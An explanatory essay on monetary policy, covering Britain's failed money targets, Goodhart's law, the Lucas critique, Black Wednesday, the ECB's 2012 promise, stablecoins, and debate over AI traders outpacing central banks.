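Inflation in Britain reached 22% in May 1980, about twice the American rate of 1979, and the government tried to bring it down by slowing the growth of money. If people and firms hold 8% more money each year and spend it at the same pace, total spending also grows by 8%. Slower money growth should therefore slow the growth of spending and, after a while, of prices. Britain missed most of its money targets, but inflation still fell to about 3% by the autumn of 1986.

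The government targeted *broad money*, which includes savings deposits as well as cash and current accounts. Its measure, sterling M3 or £M3, consisted of cash in circulation and sterling deposits at British banks. The finance minister, Geoffrey Howe, announced the plan in his Budget speech of March 1980 (Hansard, 1980). He set a range for money growth of 7–11% a year until April 1981 and promised growth of around 6% by 1983–84.

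Labour ministers had published gentler targets since 1976. Hotson (2010), a junior economist at the Bank of England from 1978, describes the period in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. By his account, officials never had a usable equation for £M3, and an internal search for one in 1977 failed. The early targets served mainly to restrain government borrowing and to overcome politicians' habit of putting off interest rate rises. Financial markets forgave a miss if officials had a credible explanation. The Conservative government elected in 1979 committed itself to a four-year path that started far below the rate of inflation, and each monthly overshoot then became political news.

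### Seven years of targets

Officials could not set £M3 directly. They tracked it through an accounting identity:

growth of £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold to non-banks + bank lending + flows from abroad.

When a pension fund buys a government bond, it pays with a bank deposit, so £M3 falls. When a bank lends to a builder, the money ends up as a deposit somewhere, so £M3 rises. According to a government answer in Hansard, £M3 grew by £9.8 billion from April to September 1985. Government borrowing added £5.1 billion and bank lending added £9.7 billion, while sales of government debt removed £3.4 billion.

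Bank lending was the hardest part to control. The government raised the Bank's lending rate to a record 17% in November 1979, but borrowers reacted slowly, and a company short of cash might borrow more to pay the higher interest. The Bank also had a direct control, the "corset", which penalised banks that expanded too fast. It lost most of its effect when the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, because banks could then route the same loans through other countries. Howe ended the corset in June 1980, after warning that credit that had moved outside the banks to avoid it would return and increase £M3.

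The table compares the targets with the growth rates the government later gave in Hansard (1991). The target ranges come from Hotson and from ministers' statements in Hansard (1981), Hansard (1985) and Hansard (1987). The target periods did not match the financial years exactly.

| Financial year | Range planned in 1980 | Range later in force | Growth of £M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | 17.9% |
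| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | 14.7% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | 11.8% |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% | 8.0% |
| 1984–85 | – | 6–10% | 11.5% |
| 1985–86 | – | 5–9%, suspended in October | 16.7% |
| 1986–87 | – | 11–15% | 18.8% |

Each new range started from the level £M3 had actually reached, so the government never reversed most of the earlier overshoots. Over the four years of the original plan, £M3 grew by about 63%, compared with the 34% implied by the midpoints of the planned ranges.

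The government stopped following the target almost immediately. In July 1980 it cut the lending rate to 16% although £M3 was growing much too fast, because inflation had peaked and the economy was in recession. Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer. If he saw frost on the trees and the thermometer showed a warm day, he would conclude the thermometer was broken. The pound had also risen so far that British competitiveness worsened by 40%, which squeezed exporters regardless of £M3's growth. Hotson dates the end of strict targeting to the Budget of March 1981, when the government began to consider several measures of money and the exchange rate.

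For some years the Treasury also sold more bonds than it needed to cover its borrowing, which pulled £M3 down with little obvious effect on spending. The finance minister Nigel Lawson ended this practice in 1985 and suspended the target that October. Bringing £M3 back into range would have required higher interest rates, which the other evidence did not justify. He set one more target range, 11–15%, and £M3 grew faster than that too. In March 1987 he told Parliament that it was "probably wiser" to have no explicit target for broad money (Hansard, 1987).

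### Why money and spending came apart

The *velocity* of money is a year's total spending divided by the stock of money. Spending growth roughly equals money growth plus velocity growth, so a money target works only if officials can predict velocity. From the end of the Second World War until 1979, velocity in Britain rose fairly steadily, apart from a sharp interruption in the early 1970s. It then fell by an average of 4% a year. At that rate, spending grows by only about 8% when the money stock grows by 12%.

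Richardson's successor as governor of the Bank of England explained the change in an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*. Once the corset had gone, banks competed with building societies for mortgages, and household debt rose from about 40% of annual income to almost 70%. To fund the new lending, banks offered better terms on deposits. The share of deposits at the big London banks held in accounts that paid no interest or needed only seven days' notice fell from 71% in 1980 to 41% in 1985. Deposits had become an attractive way to save, so a company with a large balance was not necessarily about to spend it.

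Companies and financial institutions other than banks accounted for all of the fall in the velocity of £M3. Households' bank deposits only kept pace with their incomes, although their savings at building societies, which £M3 left out, grew much faster. If the Bank had treated each extra pound as a warning of inflation, it would have raised interest rates to stop companies from saving.

The banks wanted mortgage customers and their depositors wanted interest, and neither had any reason to care about the target. People had evaded the corset, a restriction that cost them money, but the later and larger break did not require evasion or falsified figures. Officials who watch only for deliberate evasion can therefore miss other changes in behavior that make a policy fail.

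### Goodhart's law and the Canadian target

Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank's governor on monetary policy, had described the problem before Britain published its first target. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern economists find in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited evidence. He had noticed that links between money and spending were breaking down in many countries, and that the link tended to break down most for the measure of money a central bank had chosen as its target.

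Selection may explain part of this. Each central bank chose the measure with the best record, and some of that record was probably luck, which would not last. Goodhart adds that authorities may change their own behaviour to report success, and the Treasury's surplus bond sales look like an example. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people now apply the name to several distinct failures.

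Goodhart still saw a use for targets despite his joke. Hotson remembers him as the only senior official at the Bank who consistently questioned the case for leaving everything to officials' judgement. Goodhart thought a published number would make it harder for politicians to delay rate rises until after the next party conference. A target can have this effect even if its link with inflation is weak, provided officials may override it when the link fails.

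In 1975 the Bank of Canada began targeting a narrower measure, M1, which consisted of cash and demand deposits (the accounts people use for payments). Inflation excluding food and energy fell from about 9% in late 1975 to 5.5% in mid-1978 (Freedman 2005, in *Reflections on October 6, 1979, and Its Aftermath*), although wage and price controls were also in force. Inflation then rose again while M1 growth kept falling. Unlike Britain, Canada could control its chosen measure, but it still failed to control inflation.

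Freedman, in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, attributes a fall of about 15% in Canadian demand for M1 in the early 1980s to two changes. Banks had started pooling companies' balances from across the country at the end of each day and investing the surplus overnight. Households could also open chequing accounts that paid interest and did not count as M1. Deregulation was not responsible, since Canada had removed its controls on interest rates more than a decade earlier.

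The other reason was that M1 was too easy to control. A small rise in interest rates led people to reduce their M1 balances enough to bring M1 back to target, but it did little to slow spending. So the central bank could meet its target while inflation built up.

Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, warned in 1975 that new payment technology might change people's habits. In *Statement prepared for the appearance of Gerald K. Bouey* (1982), he told a Senate committee that the Bank had ignored M1 for more than a year before dropping it as a target. Canada adopted targets for inflation itself in 1991. Because policy takes time to work, the Bank set it using a forecast of inflation a year or two ahead, so it still needed to know how people would respond to interest rates.

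### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas gave a general reason why such knowledge might not last. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces his argument to an earlier one by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, that higher inflation cannot reduce unemployment in the long run because workers come to expect it.

Suppose unemployment *u* depends on inflation *π* and on the inflation that people expect, *π*<sup>e</sup>:

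*u* = *u*<sub>n</sub> − 0.5 × (*π* − *π*<sup>e</sup>).

Here *u*<sub>n</sub> is the normal rate of unemployment, say 5%. When prices rise faster than people expected, wages agreed in advance turn out to be low compared with prices, so firms hire more.

In a hypothetical economy, inflation has moved between 1% and 3% for twenty years, and people have expected 2%. Unemployment has been 5.5% when inflation is 1% and 4.5% when it is 3%. An official finds that the line *u* = 6 − 0.5*π*, where *u* is unemployment and *π* is inflation, fits the data perfectly. The official concludes that permanently raising inflation from 2% to 6% will reduce unemployment from 5% to 3%.

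Unemployment falls at first. Then workers notice that prices are rising by 6% and ask for wages to match. With expected inflation, *π*<sup>e</sup>, at 6%, the line becomes *u* = 8 − 0.5*π*, and unemployment is back at 5%, with inflation three times as high as before. The slope was right, but the 6 in the official's equation depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and the new policy changed what they expected. If the official returns inflation to 2% before expectations adjust, unemployment rises to 7%, as happened on a larger scale in the United States in 1982.

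The critique applies to changes in a policy rule. If inflation had jumped to 6% for one year and people had correctly seen this as an accident, the old line would still have been a good guide. Lucas concluded that economists should build their models on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes and available technology, and work out from these how people would respond to a new rule.

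### How much it matters in practice

Most economists accept the logic, but they have had trouble finding the effect in data. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. They also tested it on British demand for money, using a *super exogeneity* test, which checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed when policy clearly did. The equation held steady, so the critique did not apply in that case.

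This can be true despite the Bank of England's experience. An equation can remain stable if it includes everything that affects the demand for money, such as the interest paid on deposits, but a target for the quantity of money will still fail if officials can't predict those influences. The Bank's economists had less success even with the equations. Hotson reports that one of them updated the Bank's work on M1 in 1982 and judged the results "useless for policy".

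In a 2003 study, Estrella and Fuhrer tested Lucas's remedy. They checked whether models in which people look ahead held up better when monetary policy changed than simpler models that only extrapolate from the past. Some of the forward-looking models were less stable. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed argued in 2005 that this was unsurprising, because past policy shifts were too small to alter the simple models much, even if people do look ahead. In 2003 Eric Leeper and Tao Zha called policy changes "modest" if they are too small to make people revise their view of how the authority behaves, and argued that the old patterns remain a usable guide for such changes.

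Other economists doubt that the tests are reliable. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super exogeneity test to data from a business cycle model and found that it could not detect the critique in small samples. A few decades of quarterly figures are a small sample, so many of the failures to find the critique may be weak evidence against it.

Lubik and Surico identified a further problem in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006, journal version 2010) by simulating an economy whose central bank at first responds weakly to inflation, as the Fed did in the 1970s, and later responds strongly. In the early period, the bank eventually raises its rate by only 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation. Borrowing therefore gets cheaper in real terms when inflation rises, so people spend more, and the expectation of inflation can be enough to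 cause it. The stronger response prevents this and makes the whole economy more stable.

A common test for a break fits an equation separately to the years before and after a policy change and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would produce. The test assumes that random disturbances are equally large in both periods. In Lubik and Surico's simulated data, the new policy had made the disturbances smaller, and the test missed a break that they knew was there. Once they allowed for the change in the size of the disturbances, they found breaks in both the simulated and the real American data.

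Lubik and Surico's result is persuasive about 1979, when the Fed changed its behaviour more than at any other time in the data. It doesn't contradict Leeper and Zha, who studied much smaller changes. A central bank can probably trust the old estimates if it moves its rate by a quarter of a point more than usual, but it can't if it adopts a different rule.

### Predicting the effect of a new rule

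McKay and Wolf offered a way around this problem in 2023. They use the economy's response to past policy surprises to predict how it would behave under a rule that nobody has tried. They reason that a builder deciding whether to borrow responds to the interest rates he expects this year and in the years ahead, regardless of whether they come from a new rule or from a one-off decision under the old one.

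Suppose that under the old rule, an oil shock raises inflation by 4 points and the central bank responds by raising its interest rate by 1 point. Past surprise rate changes show that each additional point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point. A new rule would raise the rate by a full point for each point of inflation. We can predict the effect of the same shock under the new rule by adding a surprise increase of 2 points to the old response. The rate then rises by 3 points in total and inflation rises by 3 points instead of 4, so the two rise equally, as the new rule requires.

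The real calculation covers many quarters, because spending today also depends on the interest rates people expect next year. It needs evidence on several kinds of policy surprise, including some that fade quickly, some that last, and announcements about future policy. In principle, it needs a different surprise for every future date. Economists have only a handful, and true surprises are now rare, so they choose the mix of surprises that comes closest to the new rule.

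The method requires the effects of policy to be proportional, so that a surprise of 2 points does exactly twice as much as one of 1 point. That is more plausible for ordinary fluctuations than for a banking panic. The method also requires that the policy rule affect people only through the path of policy they expect. This fails if the rule changes how people interpret prices. A shopkeeper who can charge more for her goods has to guess whether customers want them more or whether all prices are rising. If her guess depends on how strictly the central bank usually controls inflation, a new rule changes how she interprets her own prices, and economists cannot estimate that change from past surprises. Where the assumptions hold, McKay and Wolf's predictions are robust to the Lucas critique.

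### Brainard's case for caution

Even good estimates have a margin of error, and in 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how this should affect policy. Suppose an authority wants to change inflation or some other quantity by *y*, and its lever has an uncertain effect with mean *b* and variance *v*. If it sets the lever at *x*, it expects a change of *bx*, and the variance of the outcome is *vx*². The expected squared miss is then

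(*bx* − *y*)² + *vx*².

The first part shrinks as the authority pushes towards its goal, while the second part grows with every push. The sum is smallest at

*x* = *by*/(*b*² + *v*).

If the authority is certain of the effect, *v* is zero and it should push by the full *y*/*b*. If *b* and *v* are both 1, it should push by *y*/2, half as much as if it were certain.

If the goal is to lower inflation by 2 points, a full push achieves it on average, but its expected squared miss is 4, the same as for doing nothing. Half a push falls 1 point short on average, but its expected squared miss is only 2. These figures assume that the effect of half a push has a variance of 1, which is a lot of uncertainty. If the possible effects follow a bell curve, there is about a one in six chance that the push raises inflation instead of lowering it.

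Brainard's result applies to uncertainty about how strongly the lever works. Uncertainty about next year's oil price adds the same amount to the miss whatever the authority does, so it gives no reason to hold back. The formula also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad. If a problem makes itself worse, as drift might, too weak a first response can do more harm than too strong a one. Some economists, including Markus Brunnermeier, argue for blunt rules instead.

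### If agents relearn in hours

All the evidence on the Lucas critique comes from economies in which people took months or years to adjust. In the example with 6% inflation, suppose that people's expectations close half the remaining gap each year. Unemployment is 2 points lower in the first year, 1 point lower in the second, half a point lower in the third, and so on, which adds up to the same as 4 points for one year. If AI agents negotiate wages and prices and close half the gap every week, the total gain is one fifty-second as large, so an official who tries to exploit the old pattern gets almost nothing.

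The same speed would help an authority trying to reduce inflation. Bringing it back from 6% to 2% would also cause one fifty-second as much unemployment, provided that the agents believed the policy would last. An agent that had read about the Fed's retreats from earlier fights against inflation would have good reason to doubt that. Wages would also have to adjust as fast as expectations, but many employment contracts run for a year or more.

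An AI agent can read an announced rule in seconds. But if a central bank changes its rule quietly, even a very capable agent has to infer the change from the bank's decisions, which limits how fast it can relearn. The Fed, for example, has only eight scheduled meetings a year. Leeper and Zha's modest changes might therefore still work when nobody announces them. An announced change is different, because a busy shopkeeper may ignore a quarter of a point, while her agent can take it into account with almost no effort.

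A model update can also change how agents behave while policy stays the same. This is closer to what British banks did in the 1980s than to Lucas's example, in which workers responded to a change in policy. The British and Canadian changes took years, which gave Richardson time to check the money figures against other evidence and doubt them. But if an update led millions of household agents to move idle money into savings accounts every night, as Canadian banks did for companies, M1 could fall by 15% in a week. A central bank still targeting M1 would think the money supply was collapsing and cut interest rates, although nobody was spending less.

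Frequent updates would also weaken the statistical tests, which need years of data on either side of a change. Developers could partly make up for this by releasing an update to a tenth of their users first. An authority with access to the spending data could then compare the two groups' spending within days, a much better experiment than any available to Ericsson and Irons.

McKay and Wolf's method should cope well with agents that relearn quickly, because it assumes that people act on the path of policy they expect. It would fail if an update changed how agents responded to that path, since estimates based on past policy surprises would then describe agents that no longer exist. Lucas's remedy, which was to build models on tastes that policy does not change, has a similar weakness. An AI agent's actions depend on its training as well as its user's wishes, and a developer can change that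 training at any time.

Brainard's formula still holds, but its variance term depends on how many different agents there are. Suppose each buyer's response to a tax has mean 1 and variance 1. If a million buyers respond independently, the variance of their average response is close to zero, and the authority can push at full strength. If the buyers all use one of three equally popular agents, and everyone with the same agent responds alike, the variance is one third and the best push is 75% of full strength. If everyone uses the same agent, the variance is 1 and the best push is 50%. Three products already dominate agent shopping, so it is close to the three-agent case.

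Caution delays an authority less when agents respond quickly, because it can act again as soon as it sees the result. If at each step it pushes half as hard as it would if it were certain of the lever's effect, it can expect about 6% of the original gap to remain after four steps. To do this, it needs data that arrive as quickly as the agents react, and notice of when developers plan to update the agents. An update between steps could change the lever's effect, and the authority would have to start estimating it again.

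## Sterling in 1992 and traders who know a central bank's limits

British banks and savers upset the money targets of the 1980s without meaning to. In September 1992, currency traders deliberately bet that Britain would fail to keep the pound above a fixed floor against the German mark, and it failed within a day. The government had promised to defend the floor, so the Bank of England had to buy every pound offered at that price. It had to pay in foreign currency, which, unlike pounds, it could not create.

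### The floor under the pound

In October 1990, Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), an agreement among European governments to keep their currencies within set bands. Ministers hoped membership would hold down inflation after money supply targets had failed to do so. The pound's central rate was 2.95 marks and its floor was about 2.78. A British firm that raised its prices faster than its German competitors could no longer count on a falling pound to keep its exports cheap.

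Keeping this promise meant setting interest rates high enough that people wanted to hold pounds. Germany had raised its own rates to contain inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so homeowners soon paid more when interest rates rose. In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, a reconstruction of events from the Bank's archives, Naef (2022) notes that the Conservatives had made access to housing a central election promise. Traders could guess from public information that the government would hesitate to raise rates.

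The Bank's staff did not expect a crisis. On 8 September its currency dealers wrote that sterling was "uncomfortable but not under great pressure". Naef's index of pressure on European currencies, which combines exchange rates, interest rates and central bank purchases, also showed nothing unusual for the pound as late as Friday 11 September. On Wednesday 16 September it was 35 standard deviations from its average, the worst reading for any of the twelve currencies he studied in about 3,200 trading days. The index records selling only after it has begun, so it gave no warning of what traders were planning.

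On the evening of Tuesday 15 September, news agencies reported that Helmut Schlesinger, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, thought several currencies should have changed their exchange rates and could not rule out further pressure on them. The pound fell below its ERM floor overnight. A week earlier Schlesinger had met the investor George Soros, who came away convinced that the pound and the Italian lira would soon fall. Naef estimates that the pressure on the pound would have been much smaller without the reported remarks, and concludes that Britain would not have left the ERM then. But he fitted his model mostly to calmer months, and such a model will nearly always predict more calm.

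### Black Wednesday

By 9 a.m. on 16 September the Bank had spent more than £1 billion. It usually announced rate changes at 9:45, but it didn't announce the rise from 10% to 12% until 11:00, and traders took the delay as a sign of reluctance. At 2:15 p.m. the government announced a second rise, to 15%, for the next day. Selling slowed, but the pound stayed at its floor. The Bank also paid the German and French central banks to buy £150 million and let the press believe those banks were using their own money. At 4 p.m. it told other central banks that Britain was leaving the ERM. Norman Lamont, the finance minister, told the public at 7:30, and the rise to 15% never took effect.

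Some simple arithmetic shows why the rate rises did so little. Suppose a trader borrows pounds for a week, exchanges them for marks and expects the pound to fall by a fraction *d* if the floor breaks. The bet pays on average if the probability of a break that week is greater than

*p* = (*i*<sub>UK</sub> − *i*<sub>G</sub>)/(52*d*),

where *i*<sub>UK</sub> and *i*<sub>G</sub> are the British and German interest rates. With a German rate of 9% and an expected fall of 10%, a British rate of 12% deters only traders who put the probability below 0.6%. A rate of 15% raises that to about 1.2%. To deter a trader who thought the chances were even, the British rate would have had to be 260 percentage points above the German one. Sweden's central bank did raise its marginal lending rate to 500% that day, and the krona's peg still lasted only until November.

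The Bank spent $22 billion on the day, and The Herald puts its sales of foreign currency over August and September at almost $40 billion. Most of this was not lost, because the Bank received pounds in exchange. It lost money because the pound fell before it bought the foreign currency back. In March 1993 the government told Parliament that nobody could calculate such a loss "unambiguously" (Hansard, 1993). The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005), an internal paper the government later released, estimated the loss at £3.3 billion, or nearly £60 for each person in Britain. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, officials compared the reserves with what they would have been worth if the Bank had never intervened.

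The Bank had advised ministers during the day to leave the ERM. According to The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*, the Treasury papers suggest that leaving at once would have been better than draining the reserves. Leaving also freed the government to cut interest rates, which had fallen to 6% by January.

Traders attacked the franc next, and France defended it successfully. Between 17 and 25 September its central bank spent $35 billion, 50% more than Britain had spent on its worst day. French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty on European union on 20 September, the selling soon stopped, and the bank bought back all its reserves within 23 trading days at a profit of about $215 million. Naef argues that France succeeded where Britain failed because it was more committed to the ERM and had more German support. Reserves can therefore be large enough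 if traders believe that a government will accept the consequences of defending its currency, which they had good reason to doubt in Britain's case.

### A promise without a limit

In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) calmed markets with a promise that cost it almost nothing. That July, investors wanted more than 7% a year to lend to Spain for ten years, partly because they feared that the euro would break up. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of bonds with one to three years left to run, issued by governments that accepted conditions from Europe's rescue fund. Spain's ten-year rate had fallen to a little over 5% by the end of the year, and the ECB never bought a bond under the programme.

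The promise could work because fear of a default can cause one. Suppose a government must borrow 100 for a year and can raise 105 to repay it. If lenders charge 3%, it owes 103 and pays. If they fear a default and charge 8%, it owes 108 and defaults. If a central bank will lend any amount at 3%, the government can avoid that default, and private lenders have no reason to charge 8%. If the central bank can lend only 40, private lenders have to guess whether that is enough. If the government can raise only 90, it cannot repay even at 3%, and the central bank would take a loss. The conditions were meant to protect the ECB from such a loss.

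The Bank of England could run out of the marks that traders wanted in exchange for pounds in 1992, whereas the ECB could create the euros that investors wanted in exchange for bonds in 2012. But a central bank can decide to stop using even an unlimited power. In 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to keep the franc from rising beyond 1.20 to the euro, which it could do indefinitely by creating francs. It gave up in January 2015, when it judged that the policy's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The ECB's promise to buy bonds also depended on judges. Germany's constitutional court doubted that the programme was legal, and the European Court of Justice approved it only in 2015.

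The power to create money is useful only while people want the money. *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, attributes that demand to public institutions. Courts enforce debts in the national currency, the central bank keeps its value stable, and the state's power to tax backs the central bank's balance sheet. Without that support, even widely used money can fail. Merchants across Europe used the money of the Bank of Amsterdam, founded in 1609, for well over a century, but the bank lent heavily to an affiliated company, had no taxpayers behind it, and failed in the 1780s.

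### An army with only a signal corps

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman warned in *The Future of Monetary Policy* (1999) that people might stop needing central bank money. The Fed could control interest rates because banks needed its reserves to settle payments with one another. Friedman imagined people paying with electronic money from other companies, firms borrowing outside the banks, and private networks settling the payments. A shortage of reserves would then affect nobody. The central bank would be, as his subtitle put it, an army with only a signal corps, able to announce the interest rate it wanted but unable to bring it about.

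Michael Woodford replied in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money* (2000) that a central bank can set interest rates without making its money scarce. Suppose it pays banks 4% on the balances they hold with it and lends to them at 4.5%. No bank will lend to another for less than 4% or borrow for more than 4.5%, so the market rate stays between the two even if banks hold hardly any balances. A private issuer that promises to redeem its tokens in dollars has to find the dollars to pay interest, but the central bank can create them, because a dollar is by definition a unit of its own money. Charles Goodhart added that a central bank can survive losses that would ruin a private competitor, because the government stands behind it.

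Friedman answered that this fixes the rate on central bank money but perhaps not the rates that matter to households and firms. If lenders stopped moving funds between the two markets, the rates could diverge.

Events since then mostly support Woodford's view. The Fed began paying interest on reserves in 2008 and now steers the federal funds rate mainly this way. It abolished reserve requirements in 2020, and two years later, with trillions of dollars of reserves in the banking system, it had no trouble raising market rates. However, American banks still settle with one another in central bank money, so the conditions Friedman described have not yet arisen.

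### Stablecoins and payments by agents

*Stablecoins*, private digital tokens pegged to a currency, come closer to what Friedman had in mind. The issuer usually backs them with bank deposits or short-term government debt, and people can send them to one another without a bank. The BIS counted about $320 billion of them at the end of May 2026. People use them mainly to trade other crypto assets. Stablecoin transactions totaled an estimated $28 trillion in 2025, less than the largest American wholesale payment systems settle in three weeks.

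Almost all stablecoins (99.4% by value) are pegged to the dollar, so their users still count in dollars and Woodford's argument still applies. Demand for stablecoins also responds to the Fed. In *From money market funds to stablecoins*, Schnabel (2026) cites research showing that money flows out of them after American interest rates rise unexpectedly. The tokens generally pay no interest, so higher rates make them more costly to hold.

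She describes two opposing effects on monetary policy. When households swap bank deposits for stablecoins, banks have to replace cheap deposits with funding whose cost follows the policy rate closely, so a rate rise reaches borrowers faster. But some holders then move their money back into deposits, which weakens this effect. She expects the first effect to be stronger if people hold stablecoins mainly for payments. In the BIS model, even $3 trillion of stablecoins would change American output only modestly.

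One BIS finding does resemble Friedman's reply to Woodford. Holders can earn a return by lending their tokens through automated pools, and *Pushing the monetary frontier* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) notes that the yields there are still largely unrelated to the Fed's rate. If much ordinary lending moved into such pools, the Fed could set its own rate precisely and still have little influence on borrowers. For now the pools mostly serve crypto traders.

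Stablecoins also depend on the institutions they bypass. In March 2023 USD Coin, the second-largest stablecoin, fell well below a dollar because its issuer kept part of the backing at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. It recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits. *Tokenized Finance and The Perimeter of Central Banking* (Duffie, 2026) considers stablecoins unsuitable for settling trades in core markets such as government securities, and reports that central banks are reconsidering who may hold accounts with them. OMFIF's *Innovation raises the sovereignty premium* (2026) similarly concludes, from the papers at that summer's Jackson Hole conference, the Fed's best-known annual meeting, that the currency with the strongest backing gains when money moves more easily.

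Countries with weaker currencies therefore have more to lose. A family in a high-inflation country that keeps its savings in dollar tokens is less affected by its own central bank's interest rate. Countries that restrict foreign-currency bank accounts tend to have fewer of them, but the BIS found that stablecoin inflows were about the same whether or not a country restricted the use of stablecoins across borders. Friedman's warning may come true first in countries with weaker currencies, with the Fed gaining some of the influence that local central banks lose.

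AI agents could speed this up, although most of their purchases still go through ordinary checkouts, where people typically pay by bank card. Cards are poorly suited to very small purchases because the merchant often pays a fixed fee of around 30 cents. An agent that buys a single fact from a database for a tenth of a cent needs a cheaper way to pay. In 2025 the crypto company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets software pay a website in stablecoins for each request. An agent could also convert a household's wages into dollar tokens every payday, which few people would bother to do themselves. Authorities would keep some control, since stablecoin issuers can freeze the tokens at a given address and have often done so, but routinely controlling millions of small payments would be much harder.

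### Traders that can predict the central bank

Soros could anticipate what the British government would do because its weakness was public. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argued at Jackson Hole in August 2026 that AI could give traders this kind of advantage over central banks much more often. He calls the problem *asymmetric understanding* in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which is a working outline. He presents it as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh it.

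Economists usually study asymmetric information, where, for example, two traders know different facts about the next interest rate decision but agree on what a rate rise is and what it does. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other keeps mispredicting the first, even with its best model. Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Commentators could see the whole board, but they at first took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake because they did not understand why it was good.

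A central bank can often tolerate things it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it worked, and this did little harm because aspirin's effects are stable. Traders' behavior is less stable, because they change it when they find a way to profit from the central bank.

A central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data, and researchers have already used language models to simulate the Fed's policy committee. The central bank learns about traders largely from prices. When bond yields rise, it can tell whether investors expect more inflation only if it knows how they turn news into trades. If AI systems make the trades for reasons nobody can reconstruct, it learns much less from yields. Brunnermeier thinks traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank had its own AI.

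His main worry is that traders will make it too damaging for a central bank to raise interest rates. Suppose large funds borrow so heavily to buy long-term bonds that a rise of one percentage point would bankrupt them and freeze the bond market. The central bank then has to put off the rise, even if inflation calls for it. Economists call this *financial dominance*. Agents that could predict how much damage the central bank would tolerate could borrow just enough to exceed that limit. Britain's homeowners had unintentionally put the government in a similar position in 1992, but AI traders might do so deliberately, and the central bank might recognise it only afterwards.

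### Blunter rules and less ambiguity

Brunnermeier first recommends making rules simpler and stricter. A single ratio of capital to total assets gives an AI system fewer boundaries to exploit than a bank regulation with a hundred categories of risk. But the ratio penalises safe loans as much as risky ones, and Brunnermeier calls this a retreat.

Brunnermeier would also end *constructive ambiguity*, in which a central bank stays deliberately vague about whether it would rescue a troubled bank. The vagueness is supposed to discourage risky bets, but it fails if traders can predict the decision. Suppose an agent gains $10 million if it predicts correctly and loses $10 million if it doesn't. If it is right 90% of the time, it makes $8 million on average. If the central bank decides by tossing a fair coin, the agent makes nothing on average. He therefore accepts genuine randomness within announced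 limits as the only ambiguity that would still work. But a coin toss may refuse help to a sound bank, so randomness seems better suited to the timing or size of an intervention than to the decision to intervene.

Finally, he expects central banks to rely less on financial markets to pass on their decisions. They could trade bonds of all maturities, direct credit themselves or pay interest on digital money that the public holds with them. Many poorer countries already use direct tools such as ceilings on lending because their bond markets are too thin. These tools are cruder and give the central bank a larger role in the economy. Saphir, reporting from the conference for Reuters, noted that larger central bank balance sheets run against the preferences of the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh. Brunnermeier concedes that a central bank can invite an attack by committing its balance sheet, as the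 Bank of England did.

The events of 1992 and 2012 only partly support his advice. The ERM floor was about as blunt as a rule can be, and traders broke it because defending it would have required more than the government was willing to do. A blunt rule has to be one that the authority can keep even under the worst conditions. The ECB's promise left a good deal unclear, including how strict the conditions on a country would be, but it still worked because investors who bet against it risked large losses if the ECB kept its word. An AI system that could predict when the ECB would refuse to buy bonds would make that bet safer, so the same promise might be less effective today.

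### Rajan's reply

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, responded at the conference with his *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*. He asks whether the contest will really be humans against AI, since people on both sides will use it. A central bank could use AI to look for its own weak points before traders found them. In 1992 this might have persuaded the Bank to recommend leaving the ERM a week earlier and saved much of the £3.3 billion, but it would not have made the public more willing to accept higher mortgage rates. A central bank also has to explain itself to the public, while a hedge fund can keep its strategy secret, so the fund would still have an advantage if both had equally good AI. Requiring funds to report their positions would reduce that advantage.

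Rajan also doubts that people are easier to understand than AI. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses from his employer, Barings, until they destroyed the bank in 1995. Finance already has protections that don't depend on knowing people's reasons. Lenders ask for collateral, and regulators require banks to hold capital and limit how much they borrow. If a fund has $1 billion and must put down 5% of the value of each trade, it can bet $20 billion, but if it must put down 25%, it can bet only $4 billion.

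This is a strong answer to opacity, but it has gaps. Lenders usually base collateral requirements on past price swings, which may be a poor guide once AI systems do most of the trading. A limit on each fund also does little if a thousand small funds all sell at once. Rajan suggests that such correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, and recalls the crash of 1987, when many investors followed the same formula for selling as prices fell.

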